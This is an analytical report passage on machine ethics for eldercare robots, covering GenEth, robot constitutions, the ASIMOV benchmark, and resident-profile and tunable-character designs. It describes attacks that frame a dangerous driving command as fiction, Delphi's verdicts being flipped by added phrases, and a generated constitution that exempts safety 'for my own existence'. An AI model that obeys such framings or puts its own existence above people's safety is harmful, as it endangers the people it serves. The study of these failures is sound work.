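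Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test isn't enough for evaluating an autonomous system. They would rather verify a system that has a transparent design and represents its norms explicitly. GenEth's principles suit that standard rather well, because anyone can inspect the clauses and find faults that the 28 questions didn't reveal. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), by contrast, defends passing a behavioural test as a good sufficient condition for saying that an AI acts morally.

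A later experiment suggests why approval alone is weak evidence about a system's reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or the language model GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. They couldn't have based their approval on checking a list of clauses for circles or missing limits, because GPT-4 has no such list.

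### Features that change direction

In GenEth, each duty always counts in the same direction, so harm always counts against an action and benefit always counts for it. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues instead that a feature that counts for an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. For example, having borrowed a book from somebody is normally a reason to return it to her, but it stops being one if you discover that she stole the book from a library.

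Many features of care seem to be good in one situation and bad in another. An hour of conversation is good for a lonely resident. For someone who has just lost her husband and wants to be alone, it may be an intrusion, and a longer conversation would be worse than a short one.

GenEth's principles can represent part of this. A feature can lose all its force, because a clause can ignore a duty. But it can't switch from counting for an action to counting against it, because every clause consists of minimums. If an action's score on interaction rises and nothing else changes, the action can't become less preferable. The hour of unwanted conversation can't rank below five minutes of it unless the score on some other duty reflects the difference.

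If particularists are right, a system could instead learn from cases without looking for principles. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how this could work, and Marcello Guarini followed up on the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). As Anderson and Anderson describe it, his network was given no rules and classified acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences.

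Guarini concluded that some classification may be possible without consulting principles, but he argued that moral principles best explain how people reclassify cases. People do this when they notice that their judgment of a case seems inconsistent with their view of a similar one, and change their minds. A trained network gives the same answer to the same input until somebody retrains it, and classifying cases one at a time doesn't involve checking whether the answers are consistent. GenEth checks for consistency whenever the ethicist enters a new case.

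Anderson and Anderson classify Guarini's network as a form of casuistry, which settles new dilemmas by comparing them with cases whose answers people already agree on. They reject a purely case-based approach because it wouldn't identify which features are ethically relevant or how those features relate to one another. They use the dialogue to handle features that seem to change direction. If GenEth proposes the wrong direction for a duty, they take this as a sign that the case needs further description. In the mild-tablet case, benefit seemed to count against an action until the ethicist added autonomy. Benefit then counted in favour of the action, but autonomy outweighed it.

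The same method could work for the grieving resident. The ethicist could divide "interaction" into wanted and unwanted company, with a duty to maximise the first and minimise the second. Such a division is always possible if somebody can say what makes the difference. A particularist would reply that the list of exceptions may never end, since some residents say they want to be alone but are glad when a visitor stays. Each new feature also needs its own scale and cases, and if every resident needed her own features, the robot could no longer use the principle to decide how to treat the next one. The Andersons' best defence is that a medication robot deals with a narrow range of situations, so a short list may be enough, though four cases with four features don't show whether it is.

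They could also answer that some of the variation belongs in the scores. Anderson and Anderson distinguish features from factors, such as time and probability, that affect a feature's value. Grief could be another such factor. Benefiting the resident would always count in an action's favor, but an hour's conversation could score 1 on that duty for the lonely resident and −1 for the grieving one. The Nao robot's decision tree could represent this, because its tests can raise or lower a score depending on anything the robot perceives. Dancy's variation would then be a problem for the tree instead of the principle, and the robot would need some way to perceive that the resident is grieving, which none of its ten perceptions provides.

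## Principles written and applied by language models

A language model can detect grief from one remark, such as "we buried him on Tuesday", whereas none of the Nao robot's ten perceptions can register it. A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to respond to text, and a vision-language model also accepts images. Such a model can read a description of a resident's refusal, compare it with rules in ordinary English, and answer whether the robot should go ahead, without anyone having to enter a duty score first.

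Language models reopen the choice between writing principles by hand and letting the system find them. People can write the rules for the model to apply, or the model can propose the rules too. Either way, the result is a robot constitution, a list of natural-language rules that a language model applies to a robot's proposed actions. Such constitutions became practical only recently. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall why roboticists in 2009 thought they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

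### A constitution for office robots

Google DeepMind's AutoRT was an early working example. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, report using 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months to collect practice data on handling objects. One person usually supervised three to five robots, so the robots needed a way to choose their own tasks without choosing dangerous ones. The team wrote eight rules for this, plus a slot for a human command:

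- a robot may not injure a human being, must protect its own existence, and must obey human orders, with each rule giving way to the ones before it;
- it may not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things, or interact with sharp or electrical objects;
- it may not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms.

A vision-language model first described what the robot's camera showed. A language model with the rules in its instructions then proposed tasks. Next, a language model received the rules again and either assigned each task to a control method or rejected it with a reason. For example, it rejected cutting paper with scissors because of the rule about sharp objects.

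The rules helped, but the robots still needed human supervision. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable. The second step rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable ones. The team then set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, such as people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, only 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. This rose to 70% with the rules in the first step and 83% with the rules in both steps, so about one in six of the tasks that got through was still unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues warn that including a rule in a model's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

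This constitution would be no use in a care home, because its ban on tasks involving humans would stop the robot from bringing anyone a pill. Without the ban, the robot would accept every refusal, even of an essential heart drug, because a resident's "no, take it away" is a human order and obeying it doesn't injure her.

Asimov's own laws lead to the opposite result. His First Law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction", and it outranks the duty to obey, so the robot could never accept a refusal that would lead to harm. Ahn and colleagues left the phrase out because their robots had limited agency, which was reasonable for machines that tidy offices. In the medication case, leaving it out means that the resident's refusal always counts, whereas under Asimov's law it hardly ever would.

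### Rules from imagined accidents

AutoRT's rules cover only the dangers its designers thought of. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to get wider coverage by having models imagine the dangers. Their method works like this:

1. They take a random frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Nothing in it is particularly dangerous.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as putting a chainsaw on the table. An image generator then makes the change.
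3. Gemini writes several contexts for the new picture, and for each context some desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions.
4. In the same pass, Gemini writes rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions.

Context matters because the same action can be right for one robot and wrong for another. In the chainsaw picture, a robot butler clearing the dinner table should put the chainsaw away, while a demolition robot may use it to cut off a table leg. One of the resulting rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

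This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. A merging step then adds each rule to the constitution only if no earlier rule covers it and it does not conflict ethically with the others. A language model checks both conditions, but not very strictly. In one merged constitution of about 64 rules, at least five are instructions to seek guidance or clarification when the robot is unsure.

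In GenEth, a forerunner of this approach, an ethicist described each case and gave the verdict. Now the language model supplies the cases, verdicts and rules, and people review the finished text. Sermanet and colleagues want people to have the final say and to edit each constitution for its setting. For example, one generated rule tells the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would severely limit most robots but might suit some healthcare facilities.

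The method is best at finding hazards that somebody could add to a photograph. Medication refusals are harder to find this way, because a woman looking at a tablet in her palm may be about to swallow it or hand it back. The relevant facts are what she has said, why she said it and what the tablet is for. Designers could supply these facts in the written context, but they would then need a source of realistic refusals, just as Sermanet and colleagues used hospital injury reports for their questions about accidents.

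### Revising a rule after a counterexample

A robot surgeon that took the rule "a robot may not injure a human being" literally would let a patient die rather than make the first cut. Sermanet and colleagues automate the search for such cases. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule leads to a bad outcome, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats the process with the amended rule. In the surgery example, the amendment replaces the absolute ban with an instruction to minimise harm.

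The table shows what such an amendment does in care. It applies the First Law alone, read literally, to four refusals, first as Asimov wrote it and then with the "minimise harm" amendment. The last column adds an invented exception of the kind another round might produce.

| Refusal | First Law as written | "Minimise harm" | "Minimise harm, but accept competent refusals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever tablet, competent resident | notify the nurse, since she will suffer a little | accept | accept |
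| Heart tablet, she wrongly thinks she has taken it | notify the nurse | notify the nurse | notify the nurse, if the robot notices her mistake |
| Life-saving antibiotic, competent religious refusal | notify the nurse | notify the nurse | accept |
| Heart tablet, confused resident, no nurse answers | no permitted action | hide the tablet in her soup, if that harms her least | hide the tablet in her soup, if that harms her least |

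The first amendment improves the law by letting the robot compare harms. Under the original law, even an afternoon of sneezing counts as harm that the robot may not allow. The robot can now conclude that calling the nurse would upset the resident more than the sneezing does, and leave her alone.

But the amendment also removes a protection. Under the original law, the robot may not grab the confused resident's wrist and push the tablet into her mouth, because that could injure her. It may not leave her without the drug either, so it has no permitted option, and its designers would have to supply one. Under the amended law, it may do whatever harms her least. If a missed dose could cause a stroke, the least harmful option may well be to force or trick her into taking the tablet. The surgery case didn't reveal this problem because the patient there presumably wanted the operation.

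The invented exception protects the religious patient but, like Pontier and Hoorn's extra rule for full autonomy, can leave a dangerous refusal unreported. It also depends on whether she is "competent", which the robot now has to judge from a conversation without any guidance from the rule.

In the amending procedure, the model looks for a new counterexample to the latest wording. Unlike GenEth, the procedure doesn't recheck the cases that the previous wording got right. Adding this check would be fairly easy, since the model's counterexamples are already written down.

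After two rounds of amending, one published 24-rule constitution has a strange exception to its rule about putting safety first. The model cites it as "unless a greater good for humanity or for my own existence can be achieved". A care robot with a low battery could read this as permission to put a resident at more risk to reach its charger. Sermanet and colleagues intend these constitutions for research only, and a human reviewer would probably strike out the phrase. But the constitution got a perfect score in their own test, which covered seven driving situations.

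### Rules that nobody has ranked

Most generated constitutions also lack an order of priority. Suppose a resident refuses her heart tablet and forbids the robot to tell the nurse. At least three of the roughly 64 rules in the merged constitution apply. The rule to obtain consent before performing any action counts against telling the nurse. The rules to communicate concerns to the appropriate personnel and to always prioritise human safety and well-being count in favour. The word "always" may give the safety rule priority, but the robot would then also have to tell the nurse about a refused hay fever tablet.

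Ross also thought that no general rule could settle which duty is stronger, and one of the amended constitutions restates his view. It began as the single rule "Do what you think you should do as yourself in this situation". After ten rounds of amending, it had become an instruction to consider the context and choose the action that best balances all the robot's duties and the possible consequences. That is a fair summary of moral judgment, but it leaves the weighing entirely to the model. The weights are now somewhere among the model's billions of internal numbers, where a nurse can't look them up as she could look up a weight of 0.74 for non-maleficence.

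Some generated rules fit care better. Another constitution forbids a robot to withhold information from human experts when it is critical to a patient's care. It also lets the robot use personal data only in the user's best interest and with full transparency. Sermanet and colleagues generated these rules from a language model's memory of 824 works of science fiction. Together, the rules suggest that the robot could sensibly tell the nurse and let the resident know it is doing so.

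### What the ASIMOV scores measure

To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of situations with instructions that a robot might receive. One part uses the edited pictures and some new photographs, another uses injuries reported by American hospitals, and the third uses written dilemmas. A model with a constitution answers whether each instruction violates it, and a model without one answers whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that agree with human judgments. Gemini wrote the first labels for the edited pictures, and people then voted to confirm or correct them.

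The researchers ran the test in two modes. In the normal mode, the model answered as usual. In the adversary mode, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. This imitates a model that somebody has tampered with and shows how much guidance comes from the constitution itself. All scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Rules | Normal | Adversary | Average |
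|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 3 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, ten rounds of amending | 3 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 10 | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| "Do what a good person would do", one round | 2 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Generated from images | 32 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same, five rounds | 32 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
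| Generated from images, ten rounds | 128 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The main result is the 84.3% in the last row, compared with 58.6% without a constitution. Most of that gap comes from the adversary mode. In the normal mode, the best generated constitution beats having none by about 4 points. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the two models answer different questions. Sermanet and colleagues point out that "undesirable" is more ambiguous than "violates the constitution", which puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage.

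The constitution "Do no harm" scores 86.3% in the normal mode, and a lightly amended version of "Do what a good person would do" has the best normal score in the table. Both are short and give little guidance on what to do. The model can already predict fairly well which instructions people dislike, and the constitution mostly prompts it to use that ability. For a care home with an honest and capable model, the choice of constitution may therefore matter less than the choice of model.

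Long constitutions do better when the model's own values are unreliable. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" means the same to a model that has swapped good and bad, whereas "do what a good person would do" does not. But the winning 128-rule constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. A model has to process all of it before every decision, and no nurse is going to read it. A 32-rule constitution derived from science fiction reaches an average of 82.3% with about 12,500 characters, which a person could read in one sitting.

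Amending doesn't reliably improve a constitution. It raised the 32-rule text from 68.7% to 80.6% on average and lowered the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. In the normal mode, the 128-rule text fell from 85.6% to 80.6% after one round and reached 87.7% only after ten. Anyone who uses the method has to test every version on situations that resemble the robot's work.

ASIMOV doesn't closely resemble care. Of its 1,140 human labels, 789 concern the edited pictures and 163 the injuries. Only 35 concern the dilemmas that the amending procedure generated, which are closest to a conflict between duties. Most people agree that a robot shouldn't leave a lit stove unattended. A model's agreement with them is useful evidence that it recognises danger, but little evidence of whether it would accept a competent person's refusal.

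The effect of a constitution also depends on the model that uses it. On the hospital injuries, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. Each difference amounts to only a few answers and may be due to chance. Still, if a home approves a constitution and later updates the model, it hasn't approved the new combination.

Sermanet and colleagues still defend written constitutions, and would do so even if they didn't improve scores. A shared text sets one standard for different models, people can read and change it, and a model can cite the rule it relied on when it rejects an instruction. Such a citation would be of some use to a nurse, though it does not show that the rule actually produced the answer.

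They also saw errors in the citations. In a live demonstration, the model correctly allowed a knife to cut a banana once, but another time it objected because a banana is fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, citing the need to avoid harming living things, which some people would endorse. The system can attach a violation score to its answer, and it gave 92% when someone proposed using the knife on a hand. This score measures the model's confidence, not the severity of the violation, so it can't replace a duty score. For example, a model might be 99% confident that a robot is breaking a very minor rule.

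### The same refusal in other words

A program that works from duty scores gives the same answer whenever the scores are the same, but a language model works from sentences, and people can describe one event in many ways. The evening nurse may write "Mrs Hale declined her tablet", while the night nurse writes "Mrs Hale is being difficult about her tablets again". If the robot accepts the refusal after reading the first note but calls for help after reading the second, it is responding to the nurse's mood.

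An early example of this weakness was Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. Delphi had learned from people's judgments of everyday situations, and it answered a short description with a verdict instead of a rule. Users soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could turn its condemnation into approval.

In the ASIMOV results, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time when the researchers gave it no constitution and asked whether an instruction was undesirable. Agreement fell to 76.1% when they gave it the single rule "Do what you think you should do as yourself in this situation" and asked whether the instruction violated that rule. Both versions leave the moral judgment to the model, so the 7.5-point drop comes from how the researchers put the question.

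Presenting a command as fiction can have a larger effect. Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving situations from earlier research in which attackers had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, often by presenting it as part of a story. They asked a second model to check the command. In one case, the command was to accelerate into an intersection, and the surrounding text described this as a scene in a thriller. Without a constitution, Gemini approved the command, and its only criticism was a lack of suspense.

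The model answered correctly in five of the seven situations. When the researchers told it to list good and bad instructions before answering, it got six right, and when they also reminded it that the situation was real, it got all seven. With some constitutions, it got all seven right without either aid. Better instructions can therefore correct many of the errors, at least on a test this small and with attacks that the researchers already knew about.

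Some residents will joke, exaggerate or talk about the past as if it were the present when they refuse something. "You're trying to poison me" may be a delusion, a complaint about the taste or an old family joke. A care robot's designers could test for this by wording the same refusal in twenty ways that shouldn't change the robot's response, and checking that it does the same thing each time. Because a model that gives the same answer to everything would pass that test, they should also change one fact that does matter, such as what the tablet is for, and check that the answer changes.

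Duty scores don't remove the problem altogether, since the nurse's mood can also affect her answers to MedEthEx's questions. But the scores are recorded, so a colleague can dispute them.

### The walking frame in the corner

In care, a model that wrongly accepts an ordinary request may be a bigger danger than a clever attack. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) describes tests in which four language models judged whether tasks were acceptable for a robot. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. Each prompt ran only once, so the result doesn't show how often each model would make the mistake. It is still disturbing, because losing a walking frame can leave someone unable to get out of her chair without help.

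The error is easy to understand, because moving a walking frame into the corner makes the room tidier and hurts nobody at the time. The harm comes an hour later, when the person who needs it tries to get to the bathroom. A walking stick would even pass AutoRT's rules, since it is neither sharp nor electrical, may weigh less than a book, and can be moved with one arm. The rule against tasks involving humans might stop the robot, but only if the model recognises that someone relies on the stick.

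The merged constitution's rule about obtaining consent would cover this case directly. A rule helps only if the model sees that it applies, but here the task stated that permission was missing. A model given the consent rule would probably do better, though nobody should put such a robot in a resident's room before testing that. In the same study, every model also accepted some impossible tasks as feasible, which in care could mean a robot promising help it can't give.

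Later tests are closer to what robots physically do. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its models for robots, still used the first ASIMOV questions and measured agreement with human safety judgments. The model adapted for robots performed about as well as the general one. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests models on several kinds of input, and found that performance depends on whether the danger is presented in text or in another form. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, ASIMOV-2.0 covers injury risks, dangers that develop during a video, and the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much force it may use.

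The results were much worse than on the first benchmark. *ARC* reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figure doesn't show how the best systems of late 2026 perform. It does suggest that a model can score well on written questions and still have serious trouble when it must account for a real body. For example, a robot may judge correctly that it should help a resident out of her chair but pull too hard on her arm.

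Google DeepMind added a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* considers the test necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions and doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* has an incentive to stress this gap because it proposes its own remedy, but the gap matters in care. A robot may be allowed to carry tablets in one corridor but not in the next, where the residents have dementia.

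*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, also regards static text tests as a limited guide. It adds that resetting a simulation after a failure doesn't show that a robot can recover physically. Researchers simulating a care home can restart the day after the robot has moved the walking frame, but in a real care home the resident may already have tried to stand without it.

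## Whose judgments the robot should follow

A language model that agrees with most human judgments has learned from particular people's judgments or been checked against them. Every other design also relies on particular people, who chose the weights or judged the training cases. So far these have usually been engineers or ethicists, but they could also be the resident who lives with the robot, the care home that runs it, or the public.

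### A consensus of ethicists

Ross relied on the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", and the Andersons narrowed this group to ethicists. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson argues that applied ethicists who know the domain have an expertise that others lack. She doesn't want machines to copy ordinary human conduct, because people often behave badly. The Andersons also expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That seems plausible, since a care robot has no family or career to weigh against the resident's needs.

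The Andersons would not let machines decide questions on which ethicists disagree. This is awkward for a care robot because the ethicists in GenEth's test disagreed most about refusals of treatment.

In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) doubts that ethicists should have this authority. She argues that it is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics, and that careful, reasonable people hold incompatible views of a good life. She thinks the justification for a moral decision must take account of the people it affects, so designers should ask those people what matters to them. She also finds the Andersons' three duties too coarse. The duty of benefit, for example, combines physical health with mental well-being, and none of the duties clearly covers dignity or the privacy of the robot's data. Finally, a learned principle stays the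 same for every resident, however much their values differ.

This criticism is fair, though ethicists and residents are less opposed than it suggests. Ethicists already agree that a patient's fully autonomous refusal should stand, which leaves the main decision to her. But they still decide a good deal for her, such as how often the robot may ask again and when it should bring in a nurse.

### A profile of one user

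Misselhorn instead proposes a robot that learns its priorities from the person it looks after. She starts from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what people need for a good life and have a moral claim to. The list includes life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of the good. Her main examples of values to balance in care are autonomy, physical health and privacy.

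Her design has four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care about the values that matter to them, and discuss the answers with them and with ethicists in focus groups.
2. They write scenarios from daily care in which these values conflict.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into algorithms that can recognise a user's priorities and act on them.
4. During a training phase, the robot presents scenarios to its new user and asks her to choose. From her answers it builds a "moral value profile", a model of which values she holds and how she ranks them.

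In one scenario, a user hasn't moved for some time, and the robot must decide how soon and how insistently to intervene. A user who fears collapsing alone may welcome an early check, while one who prizes autonomy may find it annoying. In another scenario, the robot must decide whether to monitor a user's health constantly and report it to a hospital, which could protect the user's health but reduce their privacy.

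These two questions won't always produce a complete ranking. If she puts both autonomy and privacy above health, her answers don't show which of the two comes first. Three values make three pairs, but 14 values make 91, and few frail people would sit through 91 scenarios. The robot could skip many of them by assuming that her ranking is consistent. Even a complete ranking doesn't account for how serious the danger is. A woman who hates being asked whether she is all right after half an hour in her chair may still want an ambulance when she is lying on the floor. The scenarios would therefore have to vary the danger as well as the values.

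The robot keeps learning after the training phase. The user can evaluate its decisions, and it adjusts its profile of her. It also checks whether it is working properly, reports the result, and may switch itself off if there is a serious safety problem. Switching off prevents a faulty robot from doing harm, but someone who depends on it for her insulin would then need another source of help.

Misselhorn proposes what this report calls a learned-priority design, in which the resident supplies the verdicts. In 2019 she said that nobody had yet carried out this plan.

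### Would a moral avatar make her more autonomous?

In the later *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), Misselhorn calls the ideal version of this robot a "moral avatar", a representation or extension of its user's moral character, and examines whether it would enhance the user's autonomy.

Misselhorn distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Personal autonomy is the capacity to run your life by the values you cherish most. The robot could support it by letting a frail person stay at home, without imposing a healthy lifestyle they don't want. She thinks it might do this better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views.

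The other kind, which comes from Kant, is the capacity to choose moral principles and act on them. A person who delegates moral decisions to a machine seems to give up some of this capacity. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where the user can't do so herself, and that the user can override it at any time. Training the avatar also makes the user exercise her own moral judgment. This is one reason Misselhorn prefers explicit scenarios to a robot that infers values from behaviour. Another is that collecting data on behaviour may violate the privacy that the user values.

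A remote-controlled robot would leave every decision to the user, but it couldn't remind her to take a tablet she had forgotten.

In the medication case, the power to override means that if a resident refuses her tablet and tells the robot not to call the nurse, the robot must follow her instruction regardless of her profile. The profile is useful mainly when she is asleep, unconscious or forgetful.

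Suppose a patient told the robot during training to call the nurse if she ever refused her heart tablets. Tonight she refuses them and forbids the call. The robot must choose between the decision she made calmly, with this situation in mind, and the one she is making now. Misselhorn's override favours the present decision. Following either one could be seen as respecting her autonomy, so the designers might do best to have the robot ask her during training which it should follow.

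The avatar could therefore enhance autonomy in a substantial sense, but only if the profile is accurate and the override works. Misselhorn reports no trial and says only that the avatar "presumably" avoids paternalism better than the alternatives. Much of the benefit would come from the person staying at home, which a robot with simpler ethics might also make possible.

### A character that the care home sets

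*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* lets whoever runs the robot adjust its ethics. Virtue ethics judges conduct by character and holds that people learn to act well by observing virtuous people. The robot's "character" consists of three settings: how strongly it favours the resident's autonomy, how strongly it favours her wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. In place of virtuous people, the robot has a library of cases for which an elder-care practitioner with over ten years of experience judged which actions were acceptable.

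The robot also has two rules. It must obey the resident and report her to a care worker if she acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. It may break a rule only if the most similar cases in the library support doing so and the result fits its character. An operator can therefore change its behaviour by adjusting the settings or editing the library.

The designers tested it on a simulated resident who snoozes her reminder, then acknowledges it, but never takes the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reads several times a week, or alert a care worker immediately. The simulation covered three levels of medical importance, with examples ranging from a painkiller to insulin. In each case, the resident had missed either no earlier doses or two. In the table, "at once" means the first time she acknowledges a reminder without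 taking the medicine.

| Medicine and earlier missed doses | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate on all three | Favours wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | keeps reminding | reminds again, then records | reminds again, then records | reminds again, then alerts |
| Blood pressure tablet, none | reminds again, then alerts | reminds again, then alerts | reminds again, then alerts | alerts at once |
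| Painkiller, two | keeps reminding | reminds again, then records | keeps reminding | alerts at once |
| Blood pressure tablet, two | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once |
| Insulin, none or two | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once |

Character made no difference in the most dangerous cases, because the practitioner's judgments agreed with the rule to report. That is reassuring when the medication is insulin, but it also means that a resident's wish for more autonomy would have no effect in those cases unless somebody edited the library.

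With the moderate character, the robot kept reminding the resident after she missed two painkillers, because it judged recording the dose too bad for her wellbeing and an alert too intrusive. This compromise became nagging, which neither value supports. One of the two ethicists who assessed the robots rated it 2 out of 5, the lowest of their 48 ratings.

Otherwise the ethicists were fairly positive, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.3 for the four characters. But they rated each robot in light of its character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. One ethicist gave two autonomy-minded robots only 3 in a case where they followed that opinion, because the ethicist expected them to override it. The ratings therefore measure whether a robot acted in character more than whether its character would suit a particular resident.

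The settings also don't cover every preference. A hospice might want the robot to quietly record a missed blood pressure tablet but alert someone at once about a missed painkiller, since comfort may matter more there than blood pressure. No character would make the robot do this, so staff would have to regrade the medicines.

The designers imagine that one facility might choose strong respect for autonomy, while another might choose it only when the risk is minimal. A facility knows its residents, staff and duties, so it has a reasonable claim to some control, but it also has its own interests. In the simulation, the robot that prioritized wellbeing alerted a care worker in all six cases, and the others did so in four. A short-staffed home could therefore choose "autonomy" to reduce calls. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) sees a significant disconnect in healthcare robotics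 between the technical logic of efficiency and what caring relationships require. An "autonomy" setting could hide that disconnect.

### Asking the public, and asking the residents

The Andersons now also accept a role for public opinion. Until recently they opposed letting machines act autonomously where lives were at stake. Susan Leigh Anderson changed her mind about driverless cars, which she expects to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. She thinks people might accept them more readily if a majority could choose how the cars should behave when someone may die.

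In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose describing conflicts of values in short vignettes, collecting the public's answers, and using machine learning to extract principles from them. They would still consult experts, and suggest using citizens' preferences to decide when the experts can't agree.

Misselhorn objects that in care this would merely base paternalism on "expert opinion plus majority view". She is right about most cases in which a resident refuses a tablet. Refusing a hay fever tablet mainly affects the resident, whereas a self-driving car endangers strangers, who therefore deserve a say in how it behaves. The public has a better claim to a say in care when a robot's choices affect other people, for instance when several residents need the same nurse.

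For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at one care home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Every group agreed that autonomy should come first and that a resident could refuse to go, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before it accepted the refusal.

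They agreed less about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, and one said they didn't want to "burden" the robot. A caregiver replied that some residents can't judge the danger, and that safety then comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel summarise earlier focus groups in which older people and their carers similarly ranked autonomy highest except where safety was at risk.

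Only five of the 23 participants were residents, so these results can't establish what older people in general want. But they show that a robot's persistence could depend on whom its designers consult.

### Care ethics and the limits of a ranking

A care ethicist might consider it a mistake to search for the right ranking, whoever supplies the ranking. Joan Tronto describes good care as attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness to the person receiving it. *Designing Robots for Care* (van Wynsberghe, 2012) develops a design method from this tradition, replacing responsiveness with reciprocity to stress that care runs in both directions between two people.

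The method involves examining the setting, the task, the people involved and the type of robot, and then working out how the elements of good care appear in that situation. According to KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, the setting and the task change how people interpret and prioritize values. For example, privacy means something different when a robot helps someone bathe than when it brings her lunch. If priorities change in this way, no single ranking of privacy, safety and autonomy can be right for a whole day's care.

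Tuning the robot to each resident answers part of this objection. One resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another insisted that it ask permission, and a profile can easily store that difference.

It can also account for the task if the robot learns separate priorities for bathing, meals and medication. Zhong and Schmiedel asked their interviewees to pick the three most important values for each of the robot's six tasks, which is a practical way to start. Separate priorities require more questions, and a new task would have no profile until someone had answered the questions about it.

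The relationship between a resident and her caregiver is harder to put into a profile. A therapist in the study said that she and her colleagues always try at least twice to motivate a resident, then judge whether the resident is still deciding or has made up her mind. Caregivers learn through experience which approach works with whom. A resident may also find a third reminder kind if it comes from a nurse she has known for years, but feel nagged if a robot says the same words. A profile of the resident alone can't represent this, because her reaction depends on who is speaking to her and on their history.

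Some care ethicists go further and question whether autonomy should guide care at all, since everyone in care is dependent and vulnerable. Misselhorn answers that it is patronising to dismiss a frail person's wish for independence. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the wish, but it doesn't answer van Wynsberghe's point, because a robot can take autonomy very seriously and still need different priorities at bath time.

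Sometimes it is better to redesign the robot than to adjust its priorities. Zhong and Schmiedel describe research on a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming when the older person asked, while caregivers considered observation necessary for their work. The researchers then designed software that analyses the position of a person's joints without storing the camera images. This doesn't remove every objection to a camera in the bathroom, but it reduces a conflict that a ranking of priorities would have decided against one side. Van Wynsberghe would also have designers check whether the activity a robot joins counts as a care practice, which adjusting its priorities cannot determine.

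### Where personalisation must stop

A profile shouldn't give its owner power over other people. Misselhorn says a robot must disregard a preference for offending or injuring others, even if satisfying it would make the user happier. She avoids many other conflicts by having each robot serve a single user in their own home, not in a residential care home. She rejects personal profiles for self-driving cars because cars affect so many people.

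But there may be other people in the home. In the Durham trial, the robot prompts Brian Marquis in the apartment he shares with his wife. If he wanted constant monitoring and she valued privacy, a robot that followed only his profile would record her too. The relatives in Zhong and Schmiedel's study similarly disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family. Designers could let the profile govern only what mainly affects its owner, and require consent from anyone else the robot observes.

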